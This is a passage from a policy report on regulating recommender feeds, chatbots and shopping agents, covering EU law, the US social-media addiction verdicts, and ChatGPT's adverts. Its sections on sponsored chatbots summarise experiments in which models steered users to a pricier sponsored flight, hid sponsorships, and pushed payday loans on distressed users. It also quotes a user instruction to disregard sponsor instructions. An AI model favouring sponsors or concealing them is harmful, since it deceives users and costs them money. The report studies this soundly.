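The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may also give people rights against a recommender system. Article 22 generally protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Explicit consent is one exception, but a company that relies on it must let the person ask for human review and contest the decision.

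In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The Board says only that it "cannot be excluded" that showing someone specific content through a recommender system counts as a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably when the consequences could be serious. Recommending a cooking video almost certainly wouldn't qualify.

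Clara's case shows why the idea is hard to apply. No single weight-loss video had a serious effect on her, so she would have to argue that the whole series was one decision. Human review is also impractical for a system that selects content in a fraction of a second. Ann would have a different problem, because the Board refers to content that a system presents, and her complaint is about an apprenticeship advert that it didn't present to her.

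On Article 38, the Board advises platforms to present the feeds with and without profiling equally, not to nudge people towards the profiled one, and to respect their choice. While someone is using the feed without profiling, the platform shouldn't keep collecting and processing their data to profile them. If Clara used that feed for a month and then switched back, TikTok shouldn't have a profile of her based on what she watched during that month.

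## The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube: liability for design

The European Commission has criticised TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay in preliminary findings. In the United States, a jury has already ordered two companies to pay damages for using these features. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, and that this worsened her anxiety and depression. On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. Hers was the first social media addiction case to reach a US jury, and thousands of other people are making similar claims.

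### What the jury decided

K.G.M.'s first claim was negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Her lawyers blamed features of the platforms rather than any one post or video. These features included infinite scroll, which gives a feed no natural stopping point, and autoplay, which starts the next video without the user choosing it. According to R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, they also blamed recommendation systems that keep selecting material to hold the user's attention.

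Her second claim was that the companies had negligently failed to warn users. Meta pointed out that K.G.M. hadn't read Instagram's terms of service, so a warning there wouldn't have helped her. Her expert witness wanted large, prominent warnings instead. Her mother testified that she learned of the dangers from *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps, and would never have given K.G.M. a phone had she known earlier. Judge Carolyn Kuhl's pretrial ruling (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025) left the jury to decide whether warnings would have made a difference.

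The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta responsible for 70% of the total, or $4.2 million, and Google for 30%, or $1.8 million. At its latest rate of revenue, Meta takes in $4.2 million about every nine minutes, but a thousand similar awards would cost it $4.2 billion, which is why the companies care so much about this one. TikTok and Snap, which K.G.M. had also sued, settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

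On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M., Insurance Journal (2026) reported. That standard is fairly forgiving, because a judge reviewing a verdict asks whether the evidence could support it, not whether she would have reached it herself. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, with their full arguments to follow, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). They can use the appeals to challenge Kuhl's earlier decisions to allow a trial.

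### New Mexico's different theory

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million. The state had alleged, among other things, that Instagram's algorithms recommended would-be abusers' accounts to children. But it sued under consumer protection law, and the jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were. The penalty was the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation (Crowell & Moring, *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, 2026), which works out to 75,000 violations.

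K.G.M. had to prove that Instagram and YouTube injured her, whereas New Mexico had to prove that Meta's statements about safety were misleading. Deception is easier to show with internal documents and doesn't depend on one person's medical history. But a company can protect itself from a deception claim by promising less. A platform that admitted its feed was bad for teenagers would be harder to sue for deception, even if it didn't change the feed.

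After the jury's penalty in New Mexico, a judge ruled in August that Meta must also take measures to protect its youngest users, at a cost of another $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that the state has since won a $25 billion order over claims Meta made about privacy and content moderation on Facebook.

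### Two defences that pull against each other

Platforms in US courts usually rely on the two defences that also defeated California's laws on election deepfakes, Section 230 and the First Amendment. Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that somebody else provided. The First Amendment protects an editor's choices about what to print and where. It generally protects only lawful speech, such as a post in favour of extreme dieting, while Section 230 also shields a platform when a user's post is defamatory or otherwise unlawful.

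Ranking fits awkwardly between the two. The difficulty can be set out in steps:

1. Section 230 covers only content that somebody other than the platform provided.
2. The First Amendment covers the platform's own expression, which can include selecting and arranging other people's posts.
3. Ranking either is the platform's own expression or it isn't.
4. If it is, the First Amendment may protect it, but Section 230 may not.
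5. If it isn't, Section 230 may protect it, but the First Amendment may not.

A platform that argues hard for one defence therefore risks weakening the other. This helps plaintiffs like K.G.M. less than it seems to, because they still have to defeat both defences.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. A newspaper editor who picks ten letters for the letters page expresses a judgement about which ones deserve attention, but other people still wrote the letters. Section 230 protects publishers of other people's material, and choosing material is much of what publishers do. On this view, ranking can be the platform's own expression and still fall under Section 230, so the platform keeps both defences.

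Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about this. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after copying a "blackout challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her. The Third Circuit held that Section 230 didn't bar claims based on TikTok's recommendations, because the recommendations were TikTok's own expression. The judges thought they might have ruled differently if Anderson had searched for the video herself, because TikTok would then have been acting more like a library.

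The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). A white supremacist murdered the plaintiff's father and eight other people at a Charleston church in 2015, and she argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. The court held that sorting and arranging posts is part of publishing them, much like deciding where to put an article in a newspaper, so Section 230 barred her claims. Neither decision binds California's state courts.

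In earlier rulings, Kuhl held that Section 230 barred claims over videos that dared users to choke themselves, because other users had made the videos, Courthouse News reported. A claim like the Anderson family's might therefore have failed in the court where K.G.M. won. But Kuhl allowed claims over infinite scroll and autoplay because the companies' own engineers had built those features.

### Feeds that follow the user

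The Third Circuit based its reasoning on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could moderate content. Most justices agreed that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to what appears in a feed. But they expressly did not decide whether the same is true of a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behavior and applies no content standards.

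A California law, SB 976, stops platforms from giving children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. In August 2026 a federal judge there refused to block it, ruling that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of their own interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The judge later refused again, after Meta, Google and TikTok had argued that the feeds were protected.

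Few real feeds rank posts only by what users do, though. Brown's ranking formula rewards posts based on users' behavior, but it also penalizes clickbait and low-quality news, based on somebody's opinion about what people ought to see. Under *Moody*, the penalties look like protected expression, while the rewards might not be. A court could try to judge each part separately, but the user sees only the combined result.

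The word "mirror" also makes the platform sound more passive than it is. When Clara watches weight-loss videos but presses "not interested", TikTok's staff have already decided which signal counts for more. That decision doesn't necessarily express a message, because a company may favour viewing time only to sell more adverts.

The law also gives platforms conflicting incentives. If a feed with content standards has First Amendment protection and a feed without them doesn't, a platform has a reason to keep some standards. But under the Third Circuit's approach, those standards are evidence that the feed is the platform's own expression, which weakens the platform's protection under Section 230.

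### An endless feed of dull videos

K.G.M.'s lawyers tried to avoid both defences by arguing that the design had harmed her, whatever she watched. The obvious objection is that an endless feed would not keep anyone watching if its content were dull. Meta made a version of this argument after the trial, saying that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform itself, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

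Some invented figures for a teenager's daily viewing show why both sides have a point:

| | Feed stops after 20 videos | Feed never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Dull videos | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Videos she enjoys | 40 minutes | 100 minutes |

Meta's argument is based on the two figures for the endless feed, where replacing enjoyable videos with dull ones cuts her viewing from 100 minutes to 5, so the content seems to explain nearly everything. K.G.M.'s argument is based on the two figures for enjoyable videos, where removing the stopping point adds an hour a day even though the videos are equally good. Both comparisons are correct, because the design has a large effect only when there is something worth watching.

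The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, which it could be without being the only cause. In her pretrial ruling, Kuhl cited earlier decisions that had denied immunity even though the harm wouldn't have occurred without somebody else's content. Design that kept a teenager on an app for an extra hour a day could therefore be a substantial factor, even though the teenager would have closed the app almost immediately if the content had been dull.

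Still, Kuhl's language in June was stronger than it needed to be. She wrote that the evidence showed harm from Instagram's design "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Taken literally, that would include a feed of nothing but drying paint. It is more plausible that the harm didn't depend on any particular content. If a teenager would have lost just as much sleep watching equally absorbing cooking videos instead of football videos, it makes sense to blame the design. But if the harm came from seeing hundreds of thin bodies, the subject of the videos matters, and it is much harder to keep Section 230 out of the case.

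Recommendations are the hardest feature to separate from content, because they choose the content. An engineer can remove infinite scroll without removing any videos, but can't change a recommender system without changing what people see. Meta asked Kuhl to rule before the trial that any harm from recommended content was inseparable from other people's posts. She refused on procedural grounds, because California law doesn't let a judge decide part of a claim this way. The jury then awarded damages for negligence as a whole, without dividing them by feature. The verdict therefore supports holding companies liable for scrolling and autoplay more strongly than for ranking.

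Judges disagree even about whether Section 230 protects endless scrolling. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge handling a parallel group of lawsuits, held that it barred claims over feeds without a beginning or end. She let failure-to-warn claims continue, and Meta (2025) told a federal appeals court that Section 230 should bar those too. Requiring a warning seems easier to defend than requiring a change to the feed, because the company can tell parents about its product's risks without affecting anyone's posts.

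Some critics think the design theory is a way around free-speech protections. AEI, a free-market think tank, objects that the plaintiff's lawyers avoided both defences by treating Instagram and YouTube as defective goods instead of services that carry speech. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* reports that Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, worries about people who benefit from social media and had no voice in the trial. His concern applies more to some remedies than others. Turning off autoplay silences nobody, but a company afraid of lawsuits might make its recommender system avoid painful subjects, including posts that help people cope with them.

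### What the lawsuits have changed

The largest changes so far have come from a settlement that Meta reached with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories on 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The settlement still needed court approval when the states announced it.

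Under the terms listed by EPIC, a US privacy group, users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit by default, which only a parent can raise, and the apps will block them overnight. Teenagers will also be able to turn off autoplay or switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised, and parents can make either one the default. None of these changes requires Meta to remove posts. The time limit will probably matter more than the alternative feed, because it applies to teenagers who never open the settings.

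About 30% of the money, roughly $5 billion, depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making payments of their own. This condition addresses the commercial problem that some teenagers will open TikTok if only Instagram shuts at night.

The lawsuits also revealed evidence that audits hadn't. The states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, which they obtained through discovery, the process that forces each side in a US lawsuit to hand over relevant documents. An auditor paid by the company has less power to demand such material and less reason to use it against the company.

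But settlements leave other courts without a ruling to follow. A second test trial was due to start in Los Angeles this autumn, but Meta settled during jury selection and Snap did the same on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. The appeal in K.G.M.'s case now matters more because it could show whether the claims behind all these payments are legally sound. Goldman told Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* that the trials might be "entirely vaporized".

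Negligence law also depends on people knowing they have been hurt. K.G.M. could tell a jury what years on Instagram had done to her. Ann never saw the apprenticeship advert, so she has no comparable experience to describe, and would probably need discrimination law and someone else's audit to bring a case.

### When the company's own model wrote the words

Section 230 is a much weaker defence for a chatbot's answers than for a feed, because no other user supplied the words. The law treats anyone even partly responsible for creating content as a provider of it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text an AI system generates goes beyond choosing or arranging other people's content and so wouldn't be protected. A company could reply that its model only recombines what other people wrote, or follows the user's instructions. That argument would be most convincing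 if the chatbot had quoted a web page word for word, but it is hard to see how it would cover advice the model composed for one person.

The First Amendment is the stronger remaining defence. Character.AI, which lets people talk with AI characters, relied on it after Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024. Her 14-year-old son had taken his own life after becoming deeply attached to one of its chatbots. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's output was speech and that users had a right to receive it. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

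Conway also separated design from content, allowing Garcia to pursue product liability claims over defects in the app but not over the ideas its characters expressed. This line is even harder to draw for a chatbot than for Instagram, because a chatbot's tendency to agree with a distressed teenager is part of its design but shows up only in the sentences it writes. The companies and several families agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

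Winning such a case may not bring much money either. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's article that month, "Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy". Meta can pay billions and carry on, but a small company may run out of money before it has compensated everyone it harmed.

OpenAI now faces suits from state governments as well as families. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections"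 and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

Like New Mexico's case against Meta, the allegation about safety concerns the company's own statements, here OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT. Section 230 therefore offers OpenAI little help, and the First Amendment protects misleading commercial claims much less than other speech. The states could show that OpenAI misdescribed its product without a court having to decide whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

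Cause and effect may also be easier to examine with a chatbot. If the company has kept the conversation, a jury can read what the model wrote to one person and when. K.G.M.'s lawyers had to prove the effect of years of scrolling, in which no single post mattered much. A chat log can't prove that a person would have acted differently without the chatbot, but both sides can argue from the same text.

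## ChatGPT: writing the answer and choosing the advert

ChatGPT writes its own text, but it also makes choices about distribution. When it searches the web, it picks which sites to draw on, and since February 2026 OpenAI has shown some users adverts below the answers. The EU now regulates it as a search engine, under rules that mostly suit feeds and lists of links.

### Is a written answer a search result?

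The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026. Only Google Search and Bing had that status before, Gizmodo reported. ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

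The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and that returns results "in any format". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that they relied on the first part of this definition when they argued for designation in 2023, as ChatGPT was about to gain web access. The second part suggests that a paragraph can be a search result, just as a link can. OpenAI would also find it awkward to deny that ChatGPT is a search engine, because it has treated ChatGPT as one under the DSA's general rules in its transparency reports since 2024.

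It is still reasonable to object that the DSA doesn't cover ChatGPT. The law regulates intermediaries, which carry or store information that other people supply, and ChatGPT composes its own sentences. In the US, OpenAI would want to argue the opposite, that ChatGPT passes on other people's information, to gain the protection of Section 230. The two laws use different definitions, so a company could try both arguments, but under either one ChatGPT still selects websites before it writes anything.

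Another objection is that many people use ChatGPT for things other than search, such as getting help with a covering letter. In *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine*, Hoeijmakers (2026) writes that he uses it every day to think, write and analyse, and regards search as an add-on.

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that the extra duties apply to search, and that it is unsettled whether they apply to ordinary chat. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. But OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat could be one of those systems.

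That would make sense, because users don't always notice the boundary. Suppose Niamh, in Dublin, asks ChatGPT which electricity supplier to switch to. It might search the web or answer from its training. If it unfairly favoured one supplier, she would be equally badly off either way.

### One answer instead of a list

Suppose ChatGPT does search, and it reads eight web pages, names three suppliers and recommends one. A conventional search engine would have listed all eight pages, and Niamh could have scrolled past the first few. Second place is worth much less in a single answer than in a list of results, and Niamh is unlikely to learn about a supplier that the answer omits.

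ChatGPT's ranking criteria are hard to state. The model writes a search query, a search system returns pages, and the model selects what to use from them. OpenAI could describe the search step much as Google would. But the last step has no list of weights like those in Brown's formula for a social media feed, because the model's preference for one page over another comes from its training. OpenAI could truthfully say that ChatGPT favours relevant and reliable sources, but Niamh would learn almost nothing from that. It is also debatable how far the DSA's duty to explain ranking criteria applies here, since Article 27 refers to online platforms and not search engines. A list of the pages ChatGPT read but didn't use would probably help Niamh more than a general explanation.

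Article 38, which requires an option without profiling, does cover very large search engines that use recommender systems. For ChatGPT, such an option would presumably ignore saved memories and earlier chats. It is harder to decide whether it should also ignore the current conversation. If Niamh mentioned ten messages ago that she was short of money, ChatGPT might use this to recommend a cheap tariff. That looks like profiling, but she would be annoyed if ChatGPT ignored what she had said. A workable rule might let ChatGPT use what she has said in this conversation but nothing from earlier ones.

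An auditor has a different problem. ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor has to collect many answers. Suppose an auditor asks Niamh's question 400 times from new accounts, and ChatGPT recommends a particular supplier in 30% of the answers. The supplier then starts advertising on ChatGPT, and in another 400 answers the figure is 38%. The standard error of the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 60 tries. But the increase might be due to the supplier cutting its prices. The auditor could check this by putting the same question to a chatbot on which the supplier doesn't advertise.

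New accounts have no history, so they can't show how ChatGPT treats different people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a way to create one. Researchers build personas from survey data and have a language model act them out. They compare each persona with itself under different conditions, so that oddities in how the model acts should cancel out.

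Simulated users may still ask questions that real people wouldn't. The DSA will let approved researchers request internal data from OpenAI, but conversations are much more private than public posts, so researchers may get only totals. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to study whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. They think OpenAI's risk assessment should cover this effect too, because the DSA requires companies to consider media pluralism.

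### How OpenAI chooses an advert

The adverts began as a test in the US. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they may appear on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not on more expensive plans or in accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s. A few weeks before the EU designation, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to buy space across Europe.

OpenAI says it matches adverts to the conversation, so someone researching recipes may see one for meal kits. If several advertisers are suitable, it shows the most relevant advert first. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and can't see anyone's chats or memories.

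Money matters as well as relevance. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) describes a relevance-weighted second-price auction. Like Meta's auction, this typically multiplies each bid by a score, in this case for relevance. The winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose one electricity supplier has a relevance score of 0.9 and bids $2, for a total of 1.8, while another has a relevance score of 0.6 and bids $4, for a total of 2.4. The second supplier wins and pays $3, although its advert is less relevant to Niamh's question. OpenAI's statement that it shows the most relevant advert first is therefore incomplete, at least for the auction that Zhang and colleagues describe.

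Advertisers can also write "context hints", which describe what they offer, who might want it and when. Users don't see these hints, but the software uses them to rank adverts. A hint can connect a product to a question that doesn't mention it. For example, ChatGPT showed an advert for HelloFresh's high-protein meals to someone who had asked how to build muscle. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's system, but in more than a million comparisons using other ranking models, hints moved an advert up by an average of about half a place to just over one place.

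OpenAI will have to publish an ad repository under the DSA. It would be much more useful if it included advertisers' hints about who might want a product, because these are close to targeting choices. A repository that listed only "people asking about fitness" would leave out most of what the advertiser had requested.

SE Ranking, a search marketing company, found that 14.35% of ChatGPT's adverts had no connection to the topic of the prompt, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. The figure was above 50% for prompts about relationships and for those about news and politics.

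Matching adverts to a conversation, rather than to past behaviour as Meta does, can still treat groups differently. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge how well adverts fit queries. Some of the models' judgements about jobs, housing and credit followed common stereotypes, particularly about gender and occupation. Neither test involved ChatGPT's adverts. But if ChatGPT's ranking model had a similar bias, Ann might miss the apprenticeship advert because she had mentioned being a mother, even if OpenAI kept no profile of her.

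Paul reports in *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT for free and Go users* that users can dismiss an advert, see why it appeared, delete their advertising data and change the personalisation settings. Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search* adds that people on the Free plan can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages, but Go subscribers can't.

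OpenAI can also change its own limits. It initially kept adverts away from sensitive subjects such as health. By August it allowed some health and finance adverts and had changed the rules four times since March, according to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026).

### An audit with 91 simulated accounts

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed audit of adverts in ChatGPT, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. They used neighbourhood characteristics to create 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial groups. Across 335 prompts and 127,801 conversations, the accounts received 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers, about one for every 35 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that accounts representing lower-income people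 were more likely to see adverts, whatever their race.

The odds ratio was 0.98 for each extra $1,000 of median household income. This compounds, so over a difference of $50,000 the odds fall to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36% of what they were. If an account from the poorer area saw an advert in 4% of conversations, one from the richer area would see an advert in about 1.5%. Because the 0.98 is rounded, the 36% could be anywhere from 28% to 47%. The calculation also assumes that each $1,000 has the same effect at every income.

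The audit doesn't show what caused the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, the software may have assigned different values to some users, or the simulated accounts may have held different kinds of conversation. The evidence is also weaker than the number of conversations suggests, because they all came from 91 accounts, and conversations from the same account are likely to resemble each other. Lurie and colleagues found no significant difference by race but warned that their sample was too small to rule one out.

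It isn't clear that seeing more adverts is a harm. The audits of Meta were worrying because people like Ann could miss a job or a flat. On ChatGPT, people with lower incomes got more adverts, mostly for consumer goods, which some find a nuisance and others find useful. It would matter more if the extra adverts were for expensive loans. The gap is probably wider among all users than among the simulated accounts, since people with more money can pay for a plan without adverts.

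### An advert beside the answer or inside it

Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported OpenAI's promise that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Lurie and colleagues found that the adverts were clearly separate from the text. If Niamh sees a labelled advert under her answer, she can ignore it, and the main questions are who else saw it and why. If a supplier has paid for ChatGPT to recommend it, there is no separate item to label or ignore, and she would read the advert as advice.

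*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't check the promise because they can't see how OpenAI trains the model. SE Ranking's data offers a little reassurance, since ChatGPT's answer cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of placements, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. But nobody knows what the figure would be without advertising, and an answer can favour a company without citing its website.

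The opt-out on the Free plan could allow a better test. An auditor could ask the same questions from two sets of free accounts, one with adverts and one without, and compare which products the answers recommend. This would detect a change that applied only to accounts with adverts, but it would miss a model that OpenAI had trained to be more commercial for everyone. Such a model could create more openings for adverts without favouring any particular advertiser. For example, it could mention protein more often when people ask about muscle, which would create more openings for adverts about meals.

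### Telling a chatbot to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a company does ask a model to favour sponsors. They gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant and hidden instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. The models had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much.

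Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poorer. The flight cost twice as much for no benefit, so recommending it was bad advice for anyone, though the models may have done so more often for richer users because they could afford it.

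In a second test, the user had already chosen an airline without a sponsorship deal. Many models still mentioned a sponsored alternative, and when they did, they didn't disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops, so an auditor who checked only for accuracy would have passed every answer. US regulators can treat such concealment as deceptive, but they would first have to know about the hidden instructions.

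These experiments show that a company could make a model's answers favour advertisers with a few sentences of instructions. Ordinary quality tests might not reveal the change. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include adverts in their answers lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. The experiments don't show that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers, since the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. The models are also older than the ones most people use now.

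### Does asking for a table help?

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They also tried adding a short instruction to the user's message. The table gives the share of trials in which the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
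|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last instruction almost eliminated the effect, but the table may have contributed little. The user also asked for the cheapest acceptable flight, which was always the unsponsored one, and that request alone worked nearly as well. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table without that request. If Niamh also cares about customer service or renewable energy, a sponsor's influence would be harder to exclude.

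The instruction was also more effective than one from the company. When the company used hidden instructions to tell GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. Wu and colleagues had found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time after a similar instruction. A company that wants to protect its users should therefore test whether the model obeys.

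Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for comparisons. They also expect price-comparison sites to limit the damage. Neither is much help to someone desperate. In another test, a user said they were in financial trouble, and the model had hidden instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short, expensive loans. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

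A comparison also depends on which options the model has. In the flight experiments, it already had both options, including the cheaper one. If a sponsor could pay to keep a rival out of the search results, ChatGPT could draw up a neutral table for Niamh that didn't include the cheapest supplier.

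## Shopping and advertising agents: choices made on someone's behalf

If a chatbot recommends the wrong electricity supplier, the customer still decides whether to switch, but an AI agent can make the switch for her. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain that the user delegates a goal and the agent chooses the actions, with very little supervision.

Suppose Niamh asks an agent for a kettle under €50. It reads 40 listings, rejects 39 and orders the remaining one once she approves it. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an economic model of such purchases, distinguishes an assistant, which gives the shopper two products to compare, from an agent, which picks one and asks only for approval. The agent's advantage is that a flashy feature can't distract the shopper at the moment of choice. But Niamh's approval doesn't mean much if she has nothing to compare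 the kettle with.

Sellers can use agents too. A kettle maker can give an advertising system a goal and a budget, and the system will write the adverts, find the audience and move the money to whatever is working.

Niamh's purchase could go wrong in three ways. Her agent might favour the company that made the agent, or one that pays to be favoured. The way a shop presents its products might sway the agent. Thousands of other people's agents, built on the same model, might also all buy the same kettle, so that a small bias shifts the whole market.

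### What Meta automates for advertisers

Meta's *Ads and Commerce* pages for software developers describe an Advantage+ campaign as one in which Meta automates the audience, the budget and the placements (where the adverts appear). For adverts based on a product catalogue, Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Catalog Ads* lists what the kettle maker has to supply: a Facebook page, an account with payment details, the catalogue and an objective, such as sales or link clicks. Choosing a product audience is optional. The kettle maker doesn't need an employee to set any of this up, because Meta lets outside software create, change, pause and delete campaigns.

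In October 2026 Meta announced tools for creating a campaign through conversation, finding an audience from a plain-language description and turning still pictures into video, according to Meio & Mensagem's *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026). Some of the new features were not ready, including improved conversational guidance, which Meta was still testing, according to Hutchinson's *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (2026).

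Even an advertiser's exclusions have become less binding. Since October 2025, a default setting has let Meta spend up to 5% of a campaign's budget on each placement the advertiser excluded, PPC Land reports. If the kettle maker has a $10,000 budget and excludes two placements, Meta could still spend up to $1,000 on them.

Meta's terms from 30 October nevertheless make advertisers solely responsible for the changes its AI makes to their adverts, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026). If the AI advertises a temperature display that the kettle doesn't have, the maker is responsible under these terms. A court or regulator might disagree, since the maker may never have seen that version of the advert.

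Meta also has a conflict of interest that an employee of the kettle maker wouldn't have, because Meta both decides how to spend the budget and receives the money. It has a good reason to produce sales, since disappointed advertisers leave, but the kettle maker can't easily tell whether the last $1,000 was worth spending.

### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built an online shop with eight products per page to test how presentation affects a buyer's agent. They randomly varied the products' positions and badges, changed details such as price and rating, and had three models make about 11,600 purchases in total. The table shows the effect on a product that an agent would otherwise have picked 10% of the time.

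| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose advertised products, but much more likely to choose products with the shop's endorsement badge. A seller with the badge could charge 92% more without losing sales to Claude. A shop that wanted to promote its own kettle would therefore do better to give it a badge than to advertise it.

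Position also affected the agents' choices. Claude picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about 22.5% of the time when it was near the middle of the top row. A sponsored tag would reduce the higher rate to about 20%, so buying the better position would still be worthwhile. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item on the list, while Gemini favoured the third.

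Sellers can also adapt to the agents. Allouah and colleagues asked another model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points.

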